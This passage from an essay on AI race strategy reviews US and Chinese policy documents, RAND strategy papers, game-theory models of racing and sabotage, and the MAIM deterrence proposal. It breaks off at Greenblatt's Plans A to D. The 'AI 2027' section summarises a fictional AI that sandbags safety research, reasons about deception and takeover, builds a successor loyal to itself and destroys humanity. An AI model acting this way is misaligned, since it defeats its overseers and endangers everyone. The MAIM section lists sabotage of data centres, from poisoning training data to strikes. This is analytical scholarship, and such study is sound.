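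The plan is mostly about markets, although this sounds like Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. The officials who introduced it expect whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" to set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They want to export American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American alliance, so that these countries don't depend on China. The advantage they describe is more like Microsoft's former position in office software than the power to disarm a nuclear state.

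The plan also encourages American developers to publish the weights of their models, which anyone in the world could download. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted to guard frontier weights as military secrets. Trump's officials leave the choice to each developer and see a strategic benefit in open American models becoming the global standard. A government preparing to turn a secret lead into military supremacy would be unlikely to encourage developers to publish the weights of the country's best models.

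The officials do not seem to expect a very long lead either. They want to test whether American frontier models can help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons, partly because these models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. That reasoning makes sense if rivals are close behind, but it is hard to reconcile with any hope that the leader will stay ahead permanently.

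Some measures fit a more aggressive plan. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025, full text from AGORA) includes instructions to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects and to arrange priority access to commercial computing power for the Pentagon in a national emergency. It also provides for high-security data centres that can resist the most capable foreign states, but these are for military and intelligence work, not for the companies training the best models.

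A large part of the plan is denying chip technology to rivals. The government would explore using location checks to make sure that advanced chips are not in "countries of concern", and would extend export controls to the components of chipmaking machines. If allies sold China what the United States refused to sell it, the government could punish them with tariffs or apply US export rules to their products.

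Five months later, in December 2025, Trump loosened the controls. He announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was far more powerful than any chip Nvidia had recently been allowed to sell in China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. The administration probably would not have allowed the sales on these terms if it had thought the race would soon give one side permanent control of the world.

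AGORA lists the Action Plan as "enacted", but the White House describes its contents as policy recommendations, so they take effect only when an agency or the president acts on them. The government's *AI Action Plan* web page lists three executive orders that Trump signed on the day the plan was published. They promoted exports of American AI, sped up permits for data centres and barred the government from using "woke" AI. None concerned superintelligence or foreign AI projects.

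### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14363, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project and describes America as in "a race for global technology dominance".

The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the government's supercomputers and scientific data in one platform. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that can test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them.

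This is much less than the commission asked for. The commission wanted the government to get AGI first, whereas the Genesis Mission mainly applies AI to science. It could still speed up AI research, because its subjects include better chips, but the order has no target for AGI, no measures against rival projects and no account of what would follow victory. It even invites international scientific collaboration.

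Executive orders bind federal agencies, but only Congress can fund those agencies. Scientific American pointed out that the Genesis Mission order had no defined budget and followed deep cuts to federal research grants. The Manhattan Project built entire cities and employed more than 100,000 people. So far, the administration's comparison of the two is better evidence of how it wants people to see the Genesis Mission than of the mission's size.

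### China's offer of shared governance

Three days after the American Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It supports a leading role for the United Nations, common safety standards and help for developing countries. Li also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, which Chinese officials hoped to base in Shanghai.

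The Chinese plan does not mention winning or what would happen afterwards. It is a non-binding diplomatic proposal, and China has an interest in making it because a country that is behind in chips would gain from a rule that everyone should share them. An earlier Chinese initiative, from 2023, objected to technological monopolies and to exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, which would cover American chip controls. China could still be sincere about safety, but it has not offered to stop its own frontier projects, and the proposed organisation would have no power to stop anyone else's.

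China's domestic policy still treats AI as a competition. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called on the country to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications. The accompanying "AI Plus" campaign would spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices. These documents focus on using AI widely, which a country can do very well with models a few months behind the best.

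### Military strategy, and a missing national one

The second Trump administration's National Security Strategy, published in December 2025, is closer in tone to the essays. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* quotes its claim that AI "will decide the future of military power" and compares this to Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. In January 2026 Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to pursue dominance in military AI and to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. His order binds the department, but it concerns how American forces use AI and does not authorise them to stop other countries from building it.

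In May 2026, people sympathetic to the administration were still asking for an overall plan. Mahmood (2026) called for one in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to Trump. He argued that new models had become national security events, since some were so good at cyberattacks that their makers no longer gave the public access to them.

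The table sets out what the main documents commit each government to. "No" means that the public text contains no such provision.

| Document | Legal force | Main aim | Superintelligence? | Force against rival projects? | What happens after winning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's development plan, 2017 | Instructs Chinese officials | Leadership | No | No | No |
| US chip controls, from 2022 | Binding regulation | Denial | No | No | No |
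| US security memorandum, 2024 | Bound federal agencies | Leadership | No | No, but it has a classified annex | Global norms |
| Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | Advice to Congress | Leadership | Yes, as AGI | No | No |
| US diffusion rule, 2025 | Binding, then abandoned | Denial | No | No | No |
| US AI Action Plan, 2025 | Recommendations | Dominance and denial | No | No | An American-led alliance |
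| China's governance plan, 2025 | Diplomatic proposal | Shared governance | No | No | Does not propose winning |
| Genesis Mission order, 2025 | Binds agencies, if funded | Dominance | No | No | No |

### How much of the four-step plan governments have adopted

The US government has clearly adopted the first of the four steps, gaining a lead, and uses denial to help it do so. China's government also wants to lead, and it uses some denial too. Since 2023 it has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

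There is less evidence for the second step, turning a lead into a decisive advantage. Both countries want better weapons, but neither has published a plan to use AI to make the other's nuclear forces useless. Even turning discoveries into ordinary national strength seems unfinished. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), which RAND posted in December, argues that leading the AI frontier is "essential but insufficient". According to the article, most discoveries will come from private firms or universities and soon reach America's rivals. The government has only a short time to use them first, and it still has to build the "conversion machine" needed to do that.

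The strongest counterexample for the third step, stopping rivals' dangerous AI, is the Action Plan's instruction to gather intelligence on foreign frontier projects. This is weak evidence of an intention to attack. Sabotaging a project would require knowing where it was and how far it had got, but a government would also want that information to avoid surprises or to check whether a treaty was working. The classified annex of 2024 might contain stronger evidence, but nobody outside the government can read it.

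States rarely publish plans for sabotage. The United States never announced that it would attack Iran's uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, an operation widely attributed to it and Israel. A government may therefore have a plan that it hasn't published. In that case, neither the public nor other governments have agreed to the plan, and they can't check whether it includes limits or an ending.

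In November 2024, the same month that the commission called for a race, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. This is the one real example of prevention, and it did not require a lead in AI. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) calls the agreement modest in scope but says it could be a foundation for talks on mutual restraint in advanced AI. The agreement has no inspections or penalties, and it restricts one use of AI without restricting what anyone may build.

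Government documents contain the fewest traces of the last step, ending the arrangement. The Action Plan would turn America's present advantage into "an enduring global alliance", which is the opposite of a temporary emergency power. The Biden memorandum offers norms but sets no date or condition for giving up American pre-eminence. When a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether the AI industry should slow down, he replied, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to Common Dreams.

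In public, governments have adopted only the first step of Aschenbrenner's plan, which an ordinary trade or arms rivalry would have produced anyway. The danger is that a government could complete that step for ordinary reasons, gain far more power than it expected, and have to improvise the rest.

### RAND's six strategies, then seven

Researchers at RAND, which does much of its work for the American government, have tried to supply the missing strategy. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (November 2025) found that even after the Action Plan, people were paying relatively little attention to what a comprehensive strategy would need. They thought plans to advance the technology did not fully address a change that could affect business, government, education and war all at once. They also expected AI to take longer to affect national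 power than some enthusiasts claimed.

Mazarr and Agachi set out six archetypal strategies, each simplified to put one goal first. One prioritizes keeping the technological lead, while others put more weight on spreading AI through the American economy or sharing its benefits. On the view that spreading AI matters more, a country could have the best models and still lose ground to one that used slightly worse models in every factory and hospital. Mazarr and Agachi end with "no-regret" steps that would be useful whichever strategy the government chose.

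Two more RAND papers followed in the spring of 2026. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argued that people will benefit from AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives alongside it and rival powers remain stable enough for that to happen. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed that the United States become resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

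In September RAND published a longer paper on strategy for superintelligence, which recommends what it calls "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, gives a detailed summary. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in which strategy America picks. The paper describes seven strategies, and whether each is sensible depends on five things nobody yet knows:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits
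- whether humans and very advanced AI can live together stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one actor can gain a decisive strategic advantage
- whether anyone can suppress a domestic or foreign AI programme

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (2026) concludes that every strategy relies on unresolved assumptions and "carries a pathology", a characteristic way of going wrong. The last column below lists these failures, inferred from the assumptions.

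| Strategy | What the United States would do | What has to be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress others | One country can gain and keep a decisive advantage | America alarms its rivals but can't stop them |
| Co-development | Build superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | Rivals can share control, and humans can live with the result | The partners jointly build something none of them can control |
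| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, testing and recovery from accidents | Accidents stay small enough to recover from | One accident is too large |
| Moratorium | Seek a verified global halt above set thresholds | Countries will hold back and can check on one another | Honest countries stop and cheats continue |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Suppression works | America has stopped, its rivals haven't, and there may be a war |
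| Continuity of Society | Build hardened, self-sufficient settlements | Some people can survive hostile AI | Nobody is left to rebuild |
| Acceleration | Let competition and rapid improvement produce safety | Dangerous failures come late, or come with warnings | The first serious failure can't be undone |

Dominance is the closest of these to Aschenbrenner's plan, and RAND includes it without endorsing it. Deterrence is more like a pivotal act, since the United States would use force to end the danger from other AI projects. But the United States would also stop its own frontier work, so it would have to rely on existing weapons and influence instead of a new superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought no project could stop the others without a powerful AI. A state with a large army, control of key chip technology and many allies might have a better chance, though it would still face China's nuclear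 weapons.

RAND opposes committing to any of the seven strategies yet, because committing too early or too late removes options. A government that chose dominance today would put its money into speed and secrecy, and would find it harder to persuade China to accept a moratorium later. If it chose a moratorium today, it would have to trust other countries before it could check on them well. RAND wants the government to fund things that several strategies need, including tools for locating large amounts of computing power and for verifying agreements. It also wants emergency plans, AI safety research, and national security agencies that can adapt to AI.

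This is good advice about what to buy. Most of the strategies would work better if governments knew where the world's large AI projects were. Clark thinks current American policy is closest to acceleration and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes, headlights or seatbelts.

It gives less guidance on when to stop waiting. To keep the option of dominance, the United States has to stay at the frontier, which means building more capable AI every year. That work makes a moratorium harder, because discoveries spread and more companies come to depend on the next model. China also can't easily tell whether the United States is keeping its options open or has already chosen to dominate. Whether anyone can gain a decisive advantage may remain unknown until someone has one, and by then the other countries will have few options left.

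## Why rivals would resist

If China's leaders decide that the United States is close to a lead nobody could reverse, they can try to stop the American project while they still have the means, even if they don't yet know which strategy America has chosen. Anyone who plans to win the race needs to account for this, because rivals will risk more to prevent a more decisive win.

### The Manhattan Trap

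*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the case for racing to see what else follows from it. That case assumes that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI brought a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match gradual progress, and if it could also defeat nuclear deterrents.

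A Chinese government that believed all this would see an American project as a threat to its existence. Full-scale war with America would be about as bad as losing the race, so Katzke and Futerman expect a smaller attack before the AI is finished. China might use hackers, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that America would not escalate. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict.

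They think an American project could avoid provoking an attack in only three cases, and they find a problem with each. China might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no reason to race either. America might keep its progress secret, but data centres, electricity use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide. China might hold off because it thought it could win, but that requires a close race, in which neither side has the spare months for safety work that a lead was supposed to provide.

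If Chinese spies can copy American work, the lead disappears. The strict security that Aschenbrenner and the Harrises wanted would protect the lead, but it would also make an attack more likely, because China would then have to choose between losing and attacking.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat its owner's. To get that far ahead of other AIs, it would have to improve very quickly, so its makers would have little time to check whether controls that worked on one version still worked on the next. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is.

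If America avoided war and kept control of its AI, a few people in a company or the security services would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China. That would make a coup far easier, and the public would already have lost its say in the important decisions during the race. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive winning the race. This gives citizens a good reason to oppose one, but it may not deter a president who expects to be among those in charge.

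These arguments depend on assumptions that the political scientist James Fearon rejects in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks nuclear powers could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, a nuclear power could survive coming second, which weakens the case for both racing and attacking.

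### A race as a game

Many people who favour racing agree that it is dangerous but think it is unavoidable. They see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it believed the other would.

Two states each choose to race or hold back. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, and if both hold back, each gets 0. A catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an AI that nobody can control, is worth −10 to each. If either state races, a catastrophe occurs with probability *p*. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

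A state that races alone wins, which is worth 1 to it, unless there is a catastrophe, which has probability *p* and is worth −10. The expected value of racing alone is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10), or 1 − 11*p*. Holding is worth 0, so racing alone is better for the state than holding if *p* is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent.

If the other state is already racing, the danger is the same whatever the first state does. If the first state races too, it has an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff is −10*p*. If it holds, it loses even if there is no catastrophe, and its expected payoff is −1 − 9*p*. Racing is better for any *p* below 1.

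| What the two states do | Payoff to this state if *p* is 5% | Payoff if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.45 | −1.2 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −2 |
| Only the other races | −1.45 | −2.8 |

At 5 per cent the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both states race and each gets a payoff of −0.5, when each could have had 0 if neither had raced. Either state would gain by breaking a treaty that the other kept, so the treaty would need penalties.

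If the danger is 20 per cent, the two states face a trust dilemma. Neither would race if it were sure the other would hold back, but fear can still start a race, because each will hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 40 per cent likely to do the same. If the danger were 10 per cent, each would need to be 90 per cent sure that the other would hold back.

Katzke and Futerman are right that inspections need not be perfect, but how good they must be depends on how dangerous both governments think a race would be. The payoffs in their illustration are more encouraging. Two of them seem to be swapped, and once this is corrected, a state needs to be only about 11 per cent sure that its rival will show restraint. But a trust dilemma requires each state to prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. Preferring mutual restraint to a race is not enough, since the players in a prisoner's dilemma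 have that preference too.

In estimates given to Harris and Harris, alignment researchers typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence above the 9 per cent threshold. But presidents and generals will decide whether to race, and their estimates may be much lower.

The rule that a state should always race when its rival does assumes that the second project adds no danger. If each project instead has an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, joining the race nearly doubles the risk. When *p* is above 10 per cent, a state does better to stay out and lose the race.

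Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same two possibilities in a more general model for RAND. Two identical countries choose simultaneously between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one will build AGI. The winner receives *A* and the other country *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerated. If only one country accelerates, the other wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half.

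If both countries keep to the baseline pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that breaks away raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. On average it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss. If the loss is larger, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, where going slowly together and racing together are both stable. In the worked example, a lone racer always wins unless there is a catastrophe, so *x* is zero, the gain is 1 and the loss is 11*p*.

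In the RAND model, the temptation to race also depends on how much speed helps. If accelerating raises a country's chance of winning only from 50 to 55 per cent, its expected gain is a twentieth of the difference in value between first and second place, so a modest danger is enough to make restraint worthwhile.

In a second version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Meanwhile they earn returns from ordinary AI progress, and each can punish a rival that accelerates by accelerating too. Restraint can last if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and the returns are higher when both go slowly. But if AGI could arrive in the next round, future returns have little influence on what the countries choose. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI seemed far off, which is also when it would seem least urgent.

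Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know the payoffs and agree about the risks, and that neither can attack the other's project.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centres on such attacks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he became Meta's AI chief. They argue that the great powers are already close to a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), where any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

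A rival's project threatens a state whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone. If it keeps control, it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", enough power to overturn the nuclear balance and leave other countries at its mercy. They therefore expect states to act early, while a data centre is much easier to disable than to protect. They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic measures:

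- Espionage. Spies read developers' messages and break into their devices and offices.
- Covert sabotage. Hackers or compromised insiders tamper with training data, model weights or chip factories, so that the finished model is worse than its makers expected.
- Open cyberattacks. The attacker deletes code or disables the data centre's cooling or power supply.
- Physical attacks. The attacker strikes data centres or the power plants that serve them.
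- Wider hostilities. The attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But that precedent counts against their argument as much as for it. The United States did not attack, even though China was far weaker than it is today and had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

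They think keeping the standoff safe will take effort. Each side has to know that the other is ready to attack and how it might escalate, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They want governments to improve their cyberweapons so that missiles aren't needed, and to build large data centres far from cities. They also want chips kept from terrorists and rogue states, whom threats may not deter. Inspections would help rivals avoid attacking data centres that only run consumer services, and AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied.

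Countries would also agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which America and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. MAIM therefore conflicts with the national projects described earlier, whose supporters wanted protection against the best foreign spies. Hendrycks and colleagues want protection only against terrorists and rogue insiders. They argue that keeping out a superpower would take years, drive away the many Chinese nationals who work at American labs, and make sabotage more likely to escalate.

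One fear is that governments in an unrestrained race would accept a very high risk of catastrophe. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. In one worked example, a state would race alone at any risk up to 9 per cent, about 30,000 times Compton's limit.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that ordinary AI will make countries richer and ease relations between them, until the countries can develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits. This is a clearer ending than Aschenbrenner or Amodei offered, but it leaves open who would supervise the work and how the countries would agree on when to begin.

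### Objections to MAIM

A bid for superintelligence may be harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because from outside it may look like an AI company's ordinary work. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for specific abilities, including fully autonomous AI research, but AI can take over research gradually. By October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, thought the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become so important to AI engineering. A rival therefore risks attacking a harmless project if it acts on suspicion, or acting too late if it waits for proof.

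Hendrycks and colleagues propose better information as the answer. They say that one unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would let a state spy on most AI companies, and that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. A government might learn a great deal this way and still not know how much risk its rival will tolerate. They write that a state can expect sabotage if *any* rival finds its project too risky, which in effect lets the most nervous government set the limit.

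A state might also try to hide or harden its project. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and be very hard to expand. They add that insiders and hackers could still damage it, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction or threaten something else its owner values. These replies are convincing as long as superintelligence requires enormous data centres. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build it on widely available hardware, which would leave no obvious target. Even today, destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

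The most serious worry is escalation. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They cite work by RAND researchers on the risks of preventive attack, and an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if it could see a rival's AI improving explosively, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

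Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing threats that states can already make, not recommending attacks, and they expect cyberattacks to make missiles unnecessary. Whether cyberattacks would be enough is unsettled. For differing views, Rendall and colleagues refer readers to an essay by David Abecassis of MIRI and to *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025).

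Hendrycks and colleagues also see an advantage in attacks that leave few traces, since training runs are unpredictable and a failed one can look like bad luck. But a threat deters only people who know about it, and a lab that blames faulty chips will replace them and start again.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but rejects a world in which great powers enforce limits on AI by threatening to attack each other. It proposes that they rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

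Americans are already thinking about sabotage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wanted officials to rehearse trying to prevent China from building AGI, to work out when and how to step in. It also wanted the government to prepare to steal the technology if China got it first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about the arrival of AGI in which participants who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant cutting short the government's usual procedures. A speaker in the talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* called proposals to bomb data centres irresponsible but warned that the idea was spreading in capitals around the world. Chinese officials who expected to lose would probably reason similarly.

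### Adding sabotage to the game

Suppose a state that holds can try to sabotage one that races. The attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If it succeeds, it stops the project before it can win or cause a catastrophe. Both states then return to 0, but the racer also loses *k* in ruined equipment and delay. A lone racer's expected payoff is now (1 − *s*)(1 − 11*p*) − *sk*.

If *p* is 5 per cent and *k* is 0.5, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of successful sabotage passes about 47 per cent. If the damage lowers the racer's payoff by 1, the threshold falls to about 31 per cent. Sabotage can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, as MAIM's supporters hope.

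The other state must also be willing to carry out the threat. With *p* at 5 per cent, a state that faces a racer expects −0.5 if it joins the race and −1.45 if it does nothing. Sabotage with an even chance of success improves the −1.45 to about −0.73, before subtracting the saboteur's own losses. That is still worse than racing, so a state with a good chance of winning would race, and its threat of sabotage would not be credible.

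A state too far behind to win can't get a payoff of −0.5 by racing, so sabotage may be its best remaining choice. Even if sabotage might start a war that lowered its payoff by a further 10, the attempt would still be worthwhile as long as the chance of war was below about 7 per cent. The follower has the strongest reason to attack when the leader is far ahead, which most plans treat as the safest position.

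If racing is more dangerous, with *p* at 20 per cent, even an evenly matched rival would prefer sabotage to joining the race, provided that the attempt itself took less than 0.6 off its payoff.

RAND's second game model, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), includes sabotage from the start. In the simplest version, America and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, and each addition makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI.

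The countries in Root's model adopt sabotage as a standing policy, whereas MAIM is supposed to make sabotage unnecessary. The two RAND models also differ on the effect of repetition, which can support restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but increases rivalry in Root's. These results depend heavily on which choices the modeller gives the players, so neither model is much use as a forecast. But both suggest that countries are more likely to cooperate when they fear a common disaster more than they want the prize.

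### Making second place survivable

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy aims for resilience instead of victory, which would make coming second less frightening. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they take the Cold War as their model, but they draw almost the opposite lesson from it. Hendrycks and colleagues' MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage, while Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient AI ecosystem and new capabilities for countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. The nuclear equivalent of their approach would be to put missiles on submarines, where they could survive a first strike.

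In the worked example, resilience reduces the stakes. Suppose both countries can withstand each other's AI well enough that winning adds only 0.2 to a country's payoff and losing subtracts only 0.2. A country then benefits from racing alone only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 2 per cent, instead of 9.

Resilience against a rival wouldn't work if superintelligence could overcome every defence, as believers in a decisive advantage expect. It may not protect anyone from an AI that has escaped control, either. A nervous rival could also misread the preparations. China's government might see an American programme to protect data centres against attack as the start of a race.

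### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom had earlier written *Against racing to AGI*, question whether America and China are both racing. They don't think China's public statements and actions clearly show that it wants to beat America to superintelligence. In their view, the talk of a race comes mainly from Americans, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in competitive policies. They also doubt that America has consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. But if enough American officials believe there is a race, China may feel it has to join.

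The triple risk in the paper's title is that a country which starts a race may lose it, cause a war, or lose control of its AI. In the paper's account, a war could start in several ways besides an attack on a data centre. Governments can't measure AI power as reliably as they can count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis confident of winning. A weaker nuclear state that feared a surprise attack might let machines decide when to launch. A race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. These dangers would exist even if superintelligence gave no one a decisive advantage, because leaders only have to fear that it will.

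Many officials still think of superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues point out that this makes them less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control.

They recommend that countries share safety research even while competing. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental launch would have hurt both countries.

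Sharing safety research could start a race. In the worked example, research that cut the danger from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, so two states that had been holding back might begin to race. If they were already racing, the same research would raise each state's payoff from −2 to −0.5. The case for sharing is therefore strongest if a race has already begun.

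### Whether a pivotal act would provoke the same response

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast MAIM with Yudkowsky's idea of melting all GPUs, but by their own reasoning a project that prepared a pivotal act would be an obvious target. It would be building an AI able to shut down other countries' projects against their will, and no foreign government could be sure it would stop there. The project's own government would also be alarmed and could send the police to stop it.

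A limited aim might still make a rival less likely to resist. Suppose the project carried out a pivotal act that only stopped the rival's dangerous AI work. If the rival would lose 0.3 from this, and the AI used had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the rival's expected payoff would be about −0.8. Joining a race with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would give it −1, so it would do better to accept the pivotal act. But if it thought the project would go on to dominate it, its expected payoff from accepting would be −1.45, and it would do better to race.

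A rival's response depends largely on whether it believes the project will do one job and stop. To reassure the rival, the project could let foreign inspectors examine its AI, accept the same limits it imposed on others, or give the rival a say in whether to use the AI at all. But inspectors would also learn where the project was and how to disable it. Secrecy would make sabotage harder but reassure nobody, and a government that discovered a secret project would probably assume the worst about its aims.

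A rival with a real say in whether to carry out a pivotal act would have much less reason to attack. But the act would then need the rival's consent, and Yudkowsky proposed pivotal acts because he expected other developers to refuse to stop.

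## Plans that spend a lead on safety work

A project that is ahead of its rivals can slow down and use the time to make its AI safe. Writers on AI strategy call this "burning the lead", because the lead shrinks during the slowdown. Once the lead is gone, the project has to race again, stop its rivals by force or make a deal with them.

### The two endings of "AI 2027"

The best-known account of this choice is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the 2019 essay on slow takeoffs, now runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published the scenario. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with him, say that millions of people have read it, including Vice-President JD Vance.

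The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of an AI researcher called Agent-4, each at about 50 times human thinking speed. The company makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. DeepCent, which has been working from a stolen earlier model, is two months behind.

OpenBrain's staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better at some safety research when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been deliberately doing the work badly. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 help design a more transparent successor. Other staff reply that the evidence is circumstantial and that a pause could let China take the lead. A committee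 of company executives and government officials has to decide.

In the "race" ending, the committee lets the work continue after some quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and the AIs eventually wipe out humanity. America keeps its lead over China throughout, but neither government ends up with any power.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to weaker models and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. The government helps by giving it the computing power of other American AI companies. Officials had planned for this in August, and expected it to raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for DeepCent. Humans survive, but a small group of executives and officials controls the superintelligence. *AI 2040*, a sequel the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, sums up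 the two outcomes as extinction and "irreversible concentration of power".

Two months is enough in the story because AI does nearly all the research. At a rate of one year's progress per week, two months is enough time for about eight years' worth of work. But the researchers are copies of an AI that nobody trusts, and the older model that OpenBrain trusts more is slower. So as AI speeds up research, a short lead seems more valuable but becomes harder to use safely.

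*AI 2027* does not recommend its slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would be most likely to leave humans in control from the same starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore poor evidence that spending a two-month lead on safety work would succeed.

### Plans A to D

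A lead might last much longer than two months if a government or a treaty protected it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted the possibilities by how much political will each requires. In the scheme that Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, set out, more political will buys more time for safety work:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation and gives developers about ten years.
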